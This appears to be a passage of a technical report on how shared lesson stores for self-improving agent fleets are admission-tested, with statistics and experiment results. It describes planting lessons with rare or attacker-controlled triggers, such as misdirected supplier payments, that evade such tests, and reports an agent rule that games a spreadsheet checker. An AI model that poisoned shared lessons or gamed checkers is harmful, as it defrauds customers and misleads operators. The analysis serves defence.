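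*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) counts wins and losses instead of setting a threshold in points. A win is a task that the agent passes only with the proposed change, and a loss is one that it passes only without it. Five wins and three losses on 50 tasks are a gain of 4 points, which would pass VALVE's threshold. But if the change had no effect, wins and losses would be equally likely, and at least five of the eight would be wins 36% of the time. All eight would be wins only 0.4% of the time. *SAGE* also limits the share of previously solved tasks that a change may break. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* similarly requires pessimistic estimates of both the gain and the harm to stay within preset limits.

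The test in ZayxShawn's paper can stop early. Each candidate starts with a stake of 1. Each time a task separates the two conditions, the test bets half of the current stake on a win, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The candidate passes if the stake reaches 20. Eight straight wins are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6, but a single loss raises the requirement to ten wins. For a useless candidate the bets are fair at best, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, whenever the operator stops. That 5% limit applies to each candidate, so 100 useless ones could still produce five false acceptances on average. A narrow lesson may also fail because it affects fewer than eight of the trusted tasks.

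### VALVE's guarantee for one comparison

The normal approximation can be poor when most paired differences are zero and a few are large. Li and colleagues use a more cautious bound that doesn't assume a bell curve. For a single candidate chosen without any knowledge of the trusted tasks, it works like this:

1. Choose the acceptable chance of error, δ. For 95% confidence δ is 0.05, and *L* = ln(1/δ) is about 3.
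2. Estimate the variance σ², here 0.025.
3. Find *M*, the most by which one task's difference can exceed the true average. A difference is never more than 1, so *M* is close to 1 when the true gain is near zero.
4. Calculate the margin *b*, which is at most √(2σ²*L* / *n*) + 2*ML* / (3*n*).
5. Subtract *b* from the measured gain. With 95% confidence, the true gain is at least the result.

With 50 tasks, the two terms in step 4 are 5.5 and 4.0 points, so the margin is at most 9.5 points. The exact form of the bound, which takes a computer to solve, gives a margin of about 7 points.

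To find the number of tasks for a chosen margin γ, the operator turns the formula around:

*n* ≥ (2*c* / (√(*a* + 4*c*γ) − √*a*))², where *a* = 2σ²*L* and *c* = 2*ML* / 3

For a margin of 2 points, *a* is 0.15 and *c* is 2, so the test needs roughly 560 tasks. The paper's appendix doesn't list this case, but it gives 680 tasks for the same margin when the operator compares four versions of the store. The appendix uses the exact form of the bound. Repeating that calculation reproduces the 680 and gives 465 for one comparison, so 560 is conservative. The normal approximation would require only about 170.

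VALVE's 50 tasks therefore can't certify an update at its 2-point threshold. Subtracting the margin from a measured gain of 2 points leaves about −5, so the test rules out only losses of more than about 5 points. The measured gain would have to exceed 7.2 points to certify any improvement. Li and colleagues don't claim that the threshold certifies updates, and call it "an empirical acceptance margin rather than a confidence level".

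### Why reusing the tasks weakens the test

The calculation above requires that the trusted tasks had no influence on the candidate lesson. Only the first candidate clearly meets this condition. After a few verdicts, the distilling process may have learned that lessons about credit notes tend to pass, perhaps only because the trusted set happens to contain some unusual credit notes. If so, it will write more lessons about credit notes, and the trusted tasks will have influenced the lessons they are used to test.

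Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how misleading a reused check can be. They generated examples with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could predict the labels better than a coin toss. They used half of the examples for training and kept the other half, the *holdout*, for checking. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to match the labels in the training data, kept those that also matched in the holdout, and combined 500 of them into one prediction rule. The rule was over 63% accurate on the holdout but only 50% accurate on fresh data. Each attribute had passed the check, but the checks had selected attributes that matched the labels in that holdout by chance. For the same reason, a store of lessons that all passed on the same 50 tasks can look better than it is.

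Contributors can also exploit the verdicts deliberately. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competitions where entrants predict hidden labels and a public leaderboard shows their scores. The attacker submits many random sets of answers, keeps those that score better than half, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. The vote combines their small advantages over chance, so the attacker climbs the leaderboard without learning anything about the problem. A lesson gives less direct control over individual answers, so this exact attack would be hard to repeat against an admission test. But a customer who can see which lessons enter the shared store can still try many wordings through ordinary sessions and build on those that get in.

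In practice, reuse has often done less harm than theory allows. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), researchers had reported hundreds of results on the same 50,000 ImageNet test images, yet the best models still did fairly well on newly collected ones. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop in accuracy on new images to differences between the old and new images. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that tuning a model's settings against validation data did no harm in about 60% of runs.

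This is only mildly reassuring for an operator with 50 tasks, because small sets are much easier to overfit. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimates that the best of nine equally good candidates will typically seem to gain 2.6 points on 100 tasks. In one of its experiments, SkillOpt tested 20 edits and accepted one, which raised the score on the selection tasks from 62.0 to 77.6 but lowered it by 3.2 points on tasks held back for the final check. But on a mathematics benchmark, SkillOpt gained 6 points on the selection tasks and 3.6 on the held-back ones.

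*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines how the number of examples affects a program that rewrites prompts and chooses among them. With 64 examples, the program overstated its gains by 7.2 points on one dataset and 10.5 on another. With 256, the overstatement fell to 1.4 and 4.6 points, but the real gains were no larger. A small set may therefore be acceptable to an operator who only wants the average to rise, but one who needs to know whether a particular lesson does harm can't rely on an inflated score.

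### VALVE's correction for reuse

Li and colleagues allow for reuse by counting the possible feedback the distilling process could have received. Suppose it receives only whether each candidate passed, and the operator decides in advance to run at most *T* tests. Its feedback from the trusted tasks is then a list of passes and failures. For any particular list, the next candidate would have been the same whichever tasks the operator had drawn, so the ordinary bound applies to that candidate. The operator can therefore make the bound hold for every possible list at once by dividing the permitted error among the lists.

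The number of ways in which the *k*th acceptance can come about is the number of ways to choose *k* tests out of *T*. VALVE replaces *L* in the earlier formula with

*L*ₖ = ln(number of ways / δₖ), where δₖ = δ / (*k*(*k* + 1))

The values of δₖ add up to no more than δ, so the whole run has at most a 5% chance of breaking the guarantee. For 60 tests and 50 tasks, the numbers are:

| | One fixed comparison | First acceptance | Seventh acceptance |
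|---|---|---|---|
| Ways it could come about | 1 | 60 | 386 million |
| *L* | 3.0 | 7.8 | 26.8 |
| Margin | 7 points | 14 points | 34 points |

The logarithm keeps the figure far below what 386 million possibilities might suggest, but 34 points is still too large to be useful. The paper's appendix gives the number of tasks that would be enough if every accepted update had a measured gain of 5.8 points. In a run with up to seven acceptances, limiting the possible loss from each update to 10 points takes 136 tasks, and limiting it to 2 points takes 396. The smallest number listed is 81 tasks, for three acceptances and a 10-point limit, which is still more than VALVE used.

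The correction also stops working if the distilling process receives scores. A test with 150 runs in each condition has 301 possible differences in the number of successes, so a score can give far more information than a pass or a failure. The correction therefore wouldn't cover SkillOpt, whose editing model receives scores.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues take a different approach, which limits what the answers reveal. Their procedure, Thresholdout, needs a training set that the analyst can examine freely and a holdout that only the procedure can read. For a fleet, these could be a set of practice tasks and the trusted tasks. When the analyst asks how well something performs, the procedure does the following:

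1. It calculates the average result on both sets.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a tolerance, to which it adds some random noise, it reports the training average. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the holdout average with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the tolerance is 4 points. If a lesson gains 6 points on the practice tasks and 5 on the trusted ones, the procedure will usually report 6. If another gains 9 on the practice tasks but only 1 on the trusted ones, it reports roughly 1 and uses up part of the budget. The noise hides the influence of any single task, so the distilling process can't gradually infer which tasks are in the trusted set.

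This keeps very many answers accurate, provided that few candidates do much better on the practice tasks than on the trusted ones. In the random-label experiment, it prevented the false 63%. But it needs a lot of data. That experiment used a holdout of 10,000 examples and a tolerance of 4 points, and that tolerance is too coarse for a 2-point admission threshold. With the constants in the paper's proof, guaranteeing answers to within 2 points for 60 queries and a budget of seven would take about 230 million examples. Dwork and colleagues don't intend those constants for direct use, but even a thousandth of that number would be more than an operator could supply if its clerks write each task by hand.

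They also describe a simpler procedure, SparseValidate, which answers only yes or no and limits both how many questions it takes and how often it may give the rarer answer. Its proof counts possible sequences of answers, much as VALVE's does. An operator can follow the same principle by telling the distilling process only whether a lesson passed.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to keep leaderboard scores accurate. It stores the best score so far and reports a new score only if it beats the best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the entrant learns only that the attempt wasn't good enough. In a version that needs no tuning, the margin is one standard error of the paired differences. With 50 tasks and a variance of 0.025, that margin is 2.2 points, very close to VALVE's threshold.

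The Ladder works because every lucky success makes the next one harder. VALVE gets some of the same protection when it carries the accepted candidate's score forward. Of the 100 useless lessons described earlier, about 19 passed when the operator tested each one afresh. If the operator requires each one to beat the best recorded score by at least 2 points, only about one will pass on average, assuming that the lessons have no effect on any task. After that lucky acceptance, the required score is too high for most of the rest, and for many good lessons with small gains. The rule also limits the total number of acceptances, because a store that starts at 60% can gain 2 or more points at most 20 times.

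Blum and Hardt simulated the majority-vote attack with 4,000 hidden labels. The attack badly inflated scores on the ordinary leaderboard but caused only a small bias on the Ladder. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real competition through the Ladder and got almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard, so the extra protection did little harm to honest entrants.

The Ladder protects the accuracy of the best recorded score, but it doesn't show that each accepted submission was a real improvement. Its mathematical guarantee is useless for 50 tasks, because keeping the recorded score within 4 points of the truth over 60 submissions, with a 2-point margin, would take several hundred thousand examples. The protection also weakens if one person can start several ladders. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data needed grows in proportion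 to the number of accounts a participant holds. A fleet operator should therefore keep one record for the whole store instead of a separate one for each contributor.

### What to change when the test isn't good enough

Raising the threshold is the easiest remedy because it requires no extra runs, but it also rejects more lessons that bring small improvements. With 50 tasks, keeping the chance of any false acceptance across 60 tests to at most 5% would require a threshold of about 7 points. A lesson with a true gain of 5 points would then pass only 18% of the time.

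Extra attempts are useful when good tasks are scarce, but they reduce only the random variation within each task. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, the agent failed 83 of the 128 tasks in all eight baseline attempts and passed ten in all eight. Results varied between attempts on only the other 35, so more attempts at those 93 tasks would have added little. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends separating the variation between tasks from the variation within them, which helps an operator decide whether to add tasks or attempts.

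Testing lessons in batches saves runs, which the operator can use to test on more tasks. Testing six lessons separately on 50 tasks each takes as many runs as testing all six together on 300, and a batch of six useless lessons passes the larger test only about 1% of the time. But a batch with one good lesson and five useless ones can still pass, and all six then enter the store.

A second set is valuable because it was not used to choose the lessons. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two sets of prompts that tied at 16 correct answers on 24 development examples but differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out ones. The second set also needs to differ from the first in more than its individual tasks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) describes automatically improved agent programs that hard-coded shortcuts based on how a benchmark's questions were constructed. Such shortcuts work equally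 well on held-out questions from the same benchmark. Once the second set's results influence new lessons, the set is no longer independent, so the operator has to replace its tasks as they are used.

In the table, a useless lesson is one with no effect on any task. None of these changes helps with a trigger that is missing from every task.

| Change | Useless lesson passes | Lesson gaining 5 points passes | Runs per candidate | Choose it when |
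|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (50 tasks, three attempts, 2-point threshold) | 19% | 91% | 300 | Useless lessons do little harm |
| Raise the threshold to 3.7 points | 5% | 72% | 300 | A bad lesson costs much more than a missed gain |
| Use 200 tasks | 4% | over 99% | 1,200 | The fleet's work is varied and staff can write the tasks |
| Make 12 attempts at each task | 4% | 91% to over 99% | 1,200 | Runs are cheap, tasks are scarce and outcomes are uncertain |
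| Test batches of six on 300 tasks | 1%, if the whole batch is useless | over 99%, if the other five are useless | 300 | Most candidates are useless, or the lessons depend on each other |
| Retest passing lessons on 50 untouched tasks | 3% | 83% | 300, plus 300 if it passes | The operator has reused the main set many times |

An operator can also combine these changes. The invoice fleet has 400 trusted tasks, and running all of them for every candidate would take 2,400 runs per candidate. The operator could instead screen each candidate on 100 tasks, run the other 300 only if it gains at least 1 point, and require a gain of at least 1 point on those 300 too. With the same variance, a useless lesson would pass both stages about 4% of the time, and a lesson that gains 2 points would pass about 64% of the time. A useless candidate would take fewer than 1,100 runs on average.

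## What admission tests have achieved in experiments

VALVE's 50 tasks are too few to certify any single lesson, but testing still made a large difference to its agents' final results. Li and colleagues compared tested and untested lessons using three models (MiniMax-M2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and four open-source Python projects, for highlighting code, checking database queries, comparing data structures and processing medical images. For each of the 12 combinations of model and project, an agent worked through about 1,000 bug-fixing tasks. It attempted every task three times and wrote lessons only when some attempts succeeded and others failed. One run tested these lessons before admitting them, and another admitted them all without testing.

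Li and colleagues tested the agent before its first task and at regular intervals afterwards, using 100 other tasks from the same project, none of which were used to write or admit lessons. They also ran SkillOpt, which tests edits to a single document, and gave it 50 test tasks of its own. These were the averages over the 12 combinations:

| Lessons | Final success rate | Highest gain during the run | Gain at the end | Drawdown |
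|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | | | |
| Untested | 64.9% | 7.0 points | 0.9 points | 6.1 points |
| SkillOpt | 71.1% | 10.8 points | 7.1 points | 3.6 points |
| VALVE | 78.9% | 16.5 points | 14.9 points | 1.5 points |

*Drawdown* is the fall from an agent's best performance to its final performance. Agents with untested lessons improved at first but then lost almost all of their gains, while VALVE's agents improved more and kept most of their gains.

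A small drawdown appears even when nothing gets worse, because the best of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. At the variance Li and colleagues measured, an agent that never changed would show a drawdown of about 1.7 points over ten separate measurements. VALVE's drawdown of 1.5 points is therefore no sign of a real decline, but one of 6.1 points is hard to explain by luck.

Each combination had only one run with the test and one without, so any single result could be a fluke. The overall direction is convincing, though, because VALVE's agents finished ahead of the agents with untested lessons in all 12 combinations. That would happen about once in 4,000 times if the test made no difference and the results were independent. Filtering may not account for the whole lead. Li and colleagues point out that removing the test also removes the feedback that the model uses when it writes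 lessons.

### Smaller stores and longer runs

Across all 12 runs, the tested stores ended with 396 lessons and the untested ones with 4,446. The difference in size probably didn't cause the harm, since the retrieval program gives an agent at most 20 lessons per task, however many the store holds. With Claude on the medical-image project, the untested store had only 69 lessons, yet the agent's success rate was six points lower with them than without any. A few misleading lessons can apparently lower the success rate if agents keep retrieving them.

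A few good lessons can also be enough to raise the success rate. GPT-5.5's tested store for the data-comparison project held five lessons, and the success rate on that project rose from 64.7% to 85.0%. If most of the benefit comes from a handful of lessons, a strict test loses less of it than the number of rejections suggests.

The test also more than doubled the running time. The increase was steepest with Claude, from 34 hours to 114, though Claude also benefited most. SkillOpt took 96 hours on average, compared with VALVE's 122.

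### Uneven results

The averages conceal large differences between the models.

| Model | No lessons | Untested lessons | SkillOpt | VALVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 58.9% | 60.1% | 63.9% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.7% | 65.9% | 63.9% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 68.7% | 85.3% | 94.8% |

VALVE's lead over untested lessons was 5 points with MiniMax, 11 with GPT-5.5 and 26 with Claude. Claude also accounts for more than three-quarters of the reduction in average drawdown. Its untested lessons were unusually harmful, lowering its success rate from 79.3% to 62.0% on the project that checks database queries. The paper doesn't explain why the harm was greatest with Claude. Claude may follow written guidance more faithfully, or its success rate may have been higher to begin with. With GPT-5.5, untested lessons did no harm on any of the four projects, so an operator using that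 model would have seen little reason to test.

GPT-5.5 also did better on average with untested lessons than with SkillOpt, which tests every update. The lead came entirely from the medical-image project, where untested lessons reached 68.0% and SkillOpt 56.7%, while SkillOpt was slightly ahead on the other three projects combined. A held-out test didn't guarantee an improvement, since SkillOpt finished below the agent without lessons in three of its 12 runs.

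How the lessons are stored may explain some of this. Li and colleagues changed VALVE one part at a time, using GPT-5.5 on the medical-image project. Replacing the store of separate lessons with a single document, the form SkillOpt uses, lowered the score by 11.0 points. Reducing each lesson to one sentence lowered it by 10.0, and removing the test lowered it by 8.3, so the test was one of several design choices that mattered about equally. Each result again comes from a single run, and some of the changes altered more than one thing.

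### How many test tasks made a difference

Li and colleagues also varied the number of test tasks, using Claude on the code-highlighting project. Its success rate without lessons was 78.5%.

| Tasks in the test | Best success rate | Final success rate | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7% | 80.0% | 11.7 points |
| 10 | 87.3% | 85.0% | 2.3 points |
| 30 | 93.7% | 92.0% | 1.7 points |
| 50 | 97.0% | 92.3% | 4.7 points |

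Most of the improvement came between 10 and 30 tasks. The final difference between 30 and 50 was one success in 300 attempts, and the drawdown was larger with 50. Li and colleagues warn against concluding that any particular number is enough, since a different test admits different lessons, which changes the course of the whole run.

Surprisingly, testing on only ten tasks helped. With three attempts at each task, one extra success is enough to pass, and more than a third of useless lessons would get it on a first test. But a lesson that lowers success by 10 points would pass only about 1% of the time. Even a crude test can therefore keep out the worst lessons, which seem to have caused most of the trouble with Claude.

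### Lessons that suit the benchmark

The content of the lessons is a reason to doubt that gains this large would appear elsewhere. Li and colleagues tested 26 lessons one at a time, all from the store that Claude built for the code-highlighting project. Six raised success by 7 to 10 points. Judging by their names and summaries, all six are instructions to study the change that introduced the bug or to compare the code with an earlier version that worked. The most useful one is to inspect that whole change, list every alteration and repair them all. The 15 lessons about program behaviour or the testing environment gained at most 3.3 points each.

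This advice is sensible if the code's history contains a change that only broke things, because undoing that change is then most of the solution. In ordinary maintenance, a bug often arrives with changes that people want to keep, and finding the change responsible can be the hard part. The lessons would probably help less there. The 100 evaluation tasks can't show whether this is so, because they come from the same benchmark and share its peculiarities.

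### SkillClaw's six days

SkillClaw's experiment is closer to a fleet, with eight simulated users sharing one set of skills for six days. They worked on a benchmark of 60 tasks in six categories, and Ma and colleagues report results for four. Four categories over six nights gave 24 occasions for testing. The system tested new or changed skills on 19 of them and accepted the skills on six of those 19. On the remaining five of the 24, it had nothing new to test and reran the existing skills.

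Scores rose in all four categories, but some of the increases followed nights on which nothing had changed.

| Category | First day | Last day | Gain after a new skill | Gain after a retest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.01% | 60.34% | 6.33 points | 0 |
| Search | 22.73% | 34.55% | 7.27 points | 4.55 points |
| Creative work | 11.57% | 21.80% | 10.23 points | 0 |
| Safety | 24.00% | 32.00% | 0 | 8.00 points |

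The strangest results were in the Safety category. The system accepted changes on each of the first three nights, mostly instructions for what to do when an agent can't upload code, but the score stayed at exactly 24.00%. On the fourth night it retested the same skills, got a higher result and marked them "Accept". The next day's score was 32.00%. Ma and colleagues credit the new instructions with this improvement, but luck in the retest explains the timing better. A category has ten tasks on average, so a gain of eight points is less than one task's worth. About a third of the total gain across the four categories came without any change to the skills.

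The search skills also received an "Accept" when nothing had changed, while three retests of the social-interaction skills ended in "Reject". These five verdicts reflect only noise. They are too few to estimate an error rate, but the two acceptances suggest that a worthless new skill would have had a fair chance of being admitted.

These results can't test Ma and colleagues' claim that the deployed skills do not degrade over time. The social-interaction score is 60.34% on five consecutive days, although fresh runs of an agent would almost certainly vary. The table carries the best skills forward after each night's decision, and it appears to carry their best score forward too. A record of the highest score so far never falls, even if the agents are getting worse. Testing the claim would require running the first day's and last day's skills side by side on tasks that played no part in the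 nightly decisions. A second group of users whose system accepted every proposal would also help, but this experiment had none.

Ma and colleagues ran a smaller check on three requests of their own, chosen to isolate common failures. After one round of new skills, the average score rose from 30.4% to 72.5%. The score for saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100%, because the agent had been missing local details such as where to put the file. Finding deadlines in a text, which depends more on judgement, improved by only 7 points. Three requests are weak evidence, but the pattern is plausible because a shared lesson can supply missing local details.

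### SkillOpt without a test of its test

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, SkillOpt scored best or tied for best in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and agent program. With GPT-5.5 answering directly, the average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.8% to 82.3%. In each of six runs they describe in detail, SkillOpt accepted only one to four updates, though an update could contain several edits. A single accepted update raised the score on questions about office documents by 39 points.

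Yang and colleagues say that SkillOpt's held-out test prevents harmful proposals from accumulating, but none of their component experiments removes it. Those experiments changed the limit on edits, removed the record of rejected edits and switched off the slower updates between rounds of training. The nearest comparison is with Trace2Skill, an earlier method that distils lessons from sessions without a held-out test. It averaged 71.3% with GPT-5.5 on the same six benchmarks, 11 points below SkillOpt. The two methods also differ in several other ways, so this gap doesn't measure the value of testing.

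In one experiment, scores fell by 1.6 to 4.6 points on the three benchmarks tried when the editing model could no longer see which edits had failed. This evidence is indirect, but some of a test's value may come from what the lesson writer learns from rejections. If so, an operator that reports only passes and failures to protect its trusted tasks would lose part of that value.

SkillOpt also learned a rule that passed its admission test but could still disappoint users. On spreadsheet tasks, the rule tells agents to write calculated values into the cells even when the request mentions a formula, because the checker reads only the values. A person who asks for a formula usually wants the result to update when the data change, which a fixed number won't do. The rule passed because the held-out tasks used the same kind of checker. Yang and colleagues also moved the finished document of spreadsheet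 rules from one agent program to another, where it raised the score by almost 60 points, but they used the same benchmark.

### A comparison by another team

Outside these three projects, Lin and colleagues compared tested and untested updating on their trading benchmark. They used a generic program that proposes several versions of a skill document and saves at most one. In one condition the program accepted updates without testing them, and in the other an update had to show an improvement without making earlier cases worse. They then measured every candidate on market episodes that had not been used in the selection.

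| | Open acceptance | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Improvements missed | 0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted updates that improved results on unseen episodes | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Beneficial candidates accepted | 52.9% | 41.9% |
| Agreement between selection results and unseen results | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The safeguards halved the harmful updates and made an accepted update about three times as likely to help, but they also missed more improvements. Another analysis in the same paper gives a smaller reduction in harmful updates, of about 3 percentage points. Agents with safeguards also traded better on unseen episodes, especially when market conditions had changed, and lost less of what they had learned earlier.

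The last row of the table shows that the results used to choose an update agreed with its results on unseen episodes only a little more than half the time, with or without safeguards. Lin and colleagues conclude that safeguards stabilise performance mainly by accepting fewer updates, not by recognising better ones. Accepting fewer still helps when most candidates are useless, as they were in VALVE's experiments. But an operator who wants to find the good lessons would gain more from measuring candidates better than from making the acceptance rule stricter.

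Lin and colleagues also tested SkillOpt, and their results suggest that its average gains may hide losses in some conditions. SkillOpt improved performance on episodes similar to those it had learned from, but did worse than an agent without lessons when the opposing traders or the presentation of information changed. In another experiment, agents learned one kind of market and then three unrelated kinds. SkillOpt's performance on the first kind declined in 20.8% of cases, compared with 23.6% for an agent that learned nothing, but its average loss in those cases was nearly twice as large. These comparisons deserve some caution because Lin and colleagues also developed the method that performed best, and every agent had only five episodes to learn from.

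### Honest mistakes and planted lessons

All these experiments concern honest mistakes. For those, VALVE gives good evidence that even a noisy test can stop bad lessons from eroding an agent's gains, at least while new tasks closely resemble the trusted ones. Lin and colleagues' results point to the same conclusion in a very different kind of work.

None of the four papers reports an experiment with a lesson planted by an attacker, so none of the figures measures resistance to attack. A language model wrote each candidate lesson from ordinary work or practice tasks. The reduction in drawdown doesn't show such resistance either, because a planted lesson, like a backdoor in federated learning, can leave average performance unchanged.

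The experiments also used much narrower settings than a commercial fleet's work. VALVE's agent learned from one software project at a time, with no other users, and SkillOpt trained a separate document for each benchmark. Only SkillClaw pooled lessons from several users, and those users were simulated, relied on the same model and drew their tasks from the same set of 60. In a fleet that handles invoices for hundreds of companies, a lesson has many more chances to help one customer and harm another.

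## Why the test misses lessons that harm only under certain conditions

The "migrated" supplier lesson can pass an admission test in three ways. If no trusted task involves a migrated record, agents never follow the lesson during the test, so its effect isn't measured and the operator needs to change the choice of tasks. If a task does involve such a record but the checker looks only at the amount paid, an agent can send the money to the wrong account and still pass, so the operator needs to fix the checker. If the checker notices the wrong account, better results on other tasks can still outweigh that failure in the average, so the operator needs to change the acceptance rule.

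### When no trusted task contains the trigger

Anyone who knows about the "migrated" mark can write a task that includes it in a few hours. Usually, though, the operator doesn't know which condition to look for, and has to hope that a random selection of tasks will include it. If the trigger occurs in a fraction *p* of the fleet's work, the chance that *n* random tasks include it at least once is

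1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For the supplier lesson, *p* is 1/2,000, so the chance that at least one of 50 tasks triggers the harm is 1 − 0.9995⁵⁰, or about 2.5%. A 95% chance requires about 3/*p* tasks, which is 6,000 for this lesson.

| | Trigger in 1 task of 200 | Trigger in 1 task of 2,000 | Trigger in 1 task of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that 50 tasks include it | 22% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Chance that 400 tasks include it | 87% | 18% | 2% |
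| Chance that 6,000 tasks include it | over 99% | 95% | 26% |
| Times a day the fleet meets it | 200 | 20 | 2 |

With three attempts at each task in each of the two conditions, testing a lesson on 6,000 tasks takes 36,000 runs, almost as many as the number of tasks the fleet handles in a day. If clerks spend four hours writing and checking each task, they need 24,000 hours to produce all 6,000. The fleet gets through 50 tasks in under two minutes if its work is spread evenly over the day, and it is practically certain to meet the trigger on its first day with the lesson.

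A small test can miss even a fairly common trigger. If a trigger occurs in 5% of tasks, the fleet would meet it 2,000 times a day, but a random sample of 50 tasks would not include it about 8% of the time.

These figures assume that the operator draws the tasks at random from real work. A set built another way can leave out a whole class of conditions, and adding more tasks of the same kind won't fix that. *Skill Issue* (2026) compares two ways of building coding tasks. In two sets from SWE-smith, the collection that Li and colleagues used for VALVE, the median changes were 4 and 7 lines, and nearly all tasks changed only one file. In tasks built from changes that developers had merged into three other projects, the medians were 16, 27 and 54 lines. In the project with the largest changes, only 23% of the tasks touched a single file. Some of the difference may come from the projects themselves,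 but the SWE-smith sets would rarely expose a lesson that does harm only when a repair spans several files.

Even the tasks built from real changes were a selection, since only about one in five merged changes passed the filtering. Some of the others could no longer be undone cleanly, some broke no test when undone, and some had no tests to grade them. If a condition arises mostly in work without tests, it will be rare in such a set, however large the set is.

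### Why a planted trigger can be rarer still

An attacker can make a planted lesson harder to detect by adding conditions to it. Suppose the lesson applies only to migrated suppliers with invoices above €10,000, and one migrated invoice in 50 is that large. The attacker then gets only the largest payments, and the trigger occurs in one task in 100,000. The fleet still meets the trigger every two and a half days, but the operator would need to test about 300,000 random tasks for a 95% chance of including it.

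An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs in ordinary work, such as a reference number that no real invoice has, and supply it himself once the operator has admitted the lesson. *p* is then zero in the records from which the operator draws its tasks, so the trigger will never appear in the test, however many tasks the operator samples. The table above assumes that a trigger is as common in the trusted tasks as in later work, which is roughly true of honest mistakes but not of a trigger whose timing an attacker controls.

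Including the "migrated" mark in a test task may not be enough either, because the supplier lesson does harm only when the latest email is false. If clerks build the task from a real migrated record, the latest email will almost always be genuine, and an agent that follows the lesson will pay the right account. If the transfer garbled the account number in the master file, the agent may succeed only because of the lesson, which would give the operator a reason to admit it.

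Using a rare condition has some disadvantages for the attacker. A strange reference number in a lesson might make a reader suspicious, whereas "migrated" looks like an ordinary word from the company's records. A lesson that changes nothing on the trusted tasks also looks useless, and passes VALVE's 2-point threshold only by luck, about 19% of the time. The threshold gives much less protection against a harmful lesson that also contains sound advice, as many honest lessons do.

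### Honest lessons with a missing condition

A lesson written in good faith can be correct for one software version and harmful for another. In an invented example, version 4 of an accounting system requires agents to type a minus sign on credit notes, while version 5 adds the minus sign itself. A lesson telling agents to type the sign is correct for customers on version 4, but it turns every credit into a charge for customers on version 5. If the operator's simulated system is version 4, every credit-note task will support the lesson, and adding more of these tasks will only make the operator more confident in it. The interpretation of "last year" that one hospital user left in a shared memory is the same kind of mistake, except that it depends on a person's convention rather than a software version.

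A lesson can also be true only in the test environment. VALVE's lesson to repair everything in the change that introduced a bug may be an example. Its last step is to confirm that every line the faulty change removed is back and every line it added is gone. An agent that followed this step would delete any wanted feature added in the same change. The lesson's description limits it to changes that swapped or inverted some values, but doesn't exclude changes that also did something useful.

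This harm is a prediction from the lesson's text, and nobody has measured it. VALVE also instructs agents not to follow lessons blindly when the code contradicts them, which might prevent some of the harm.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) document a real case in *SWE-Skills-Bench*. They produced ten tasks for each of 98 published software engineering skills and ran every task once with the skill and once without it, for each of four combinations of model and agent program. One of the skills contains templates for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs from files called workflows. GitHub runs a project's own workflows from a folder called `.github/workflows`, so the skill's template puts them there. However, one task was to add four workflows to a collection of starter workflows, and its instructions named a different folder, `ci`.

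Without the skill, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 put the files in `ci` and passed all 16 checks. With the skill, it put them under `.github/workflows` and failed 14 of the 16. Two more of the skill's ten tasks went wrong in the same way. The skill's template is correct for a project's own workflows, but it matched the task so closely that the agent also copied its folder location, which contradicted the task's instructions. This skill is a published document rather than a lesson a fleet distilled from sessions, but a distilled lesson could easily contain a folder name that was right only in the project where it arose.

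The harm also seems to have depended on the model. The skill lowered Haiku's scores by an average of 22.8 points over the ten tasks, while the other three combinations gained about 0.7 points on average. An operator who tested the skill with one of those three would have admitted it on good evidence, then seen it fail after switching to Haiku.

Han and colleagues conclude more generally that a skill's value depends on the model and program that use it. One of their reasons is that 40 of the 98 skills switched between helping and hurting when the same model ran in a different program. This is weak evidence, because most of the effects were close to zero, and about half would change sign if they were due to chance alone. The GitHub case is more convincing because the same misplaced files explain all three failures.

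### When the agent does harm and still passes

The harm in the GitHub case was easy to detect because the checks looked for the files in the folder that the task named. A checker that only judged whether the four workflows were well written might have passed them, since the agent had copied a sensible template. Repeating the task wouldn't have changed this. If the checker doesn't score the harm, the measured difference is zero even when every trusted task contains the trigger.

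Some harmful lessons pass because the checker doesn't test for something users care about, as with the SkillOpt rule that put fixed numbers into spreadsheets instead of formulas. Others affect behaviour that the tasks never call for. For example, the coding agent that had learned from bug fixing refused less often.

Harm can also come too late to be scored. A simulated accounting system may mark an invoice as paid as soon as the agent sends the payment, and the run ends there. In real work, the supplier might complain a month later that the money never arrived. By then, the fleet could have sent 600 payments to the wrong account. Each of those sessions would look like a success in the logs, and the distilling process might count them as further support for the lesson.

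The operator can fix the invoice checker by comparing the account number with an independent record, as long as somebody realises the account could be wrong. A missing trigger presents the same difficulty, because a clerk who doesn't expect fraud will probably write neither a suitable task nor a suitable check.

### When the average hides the failure

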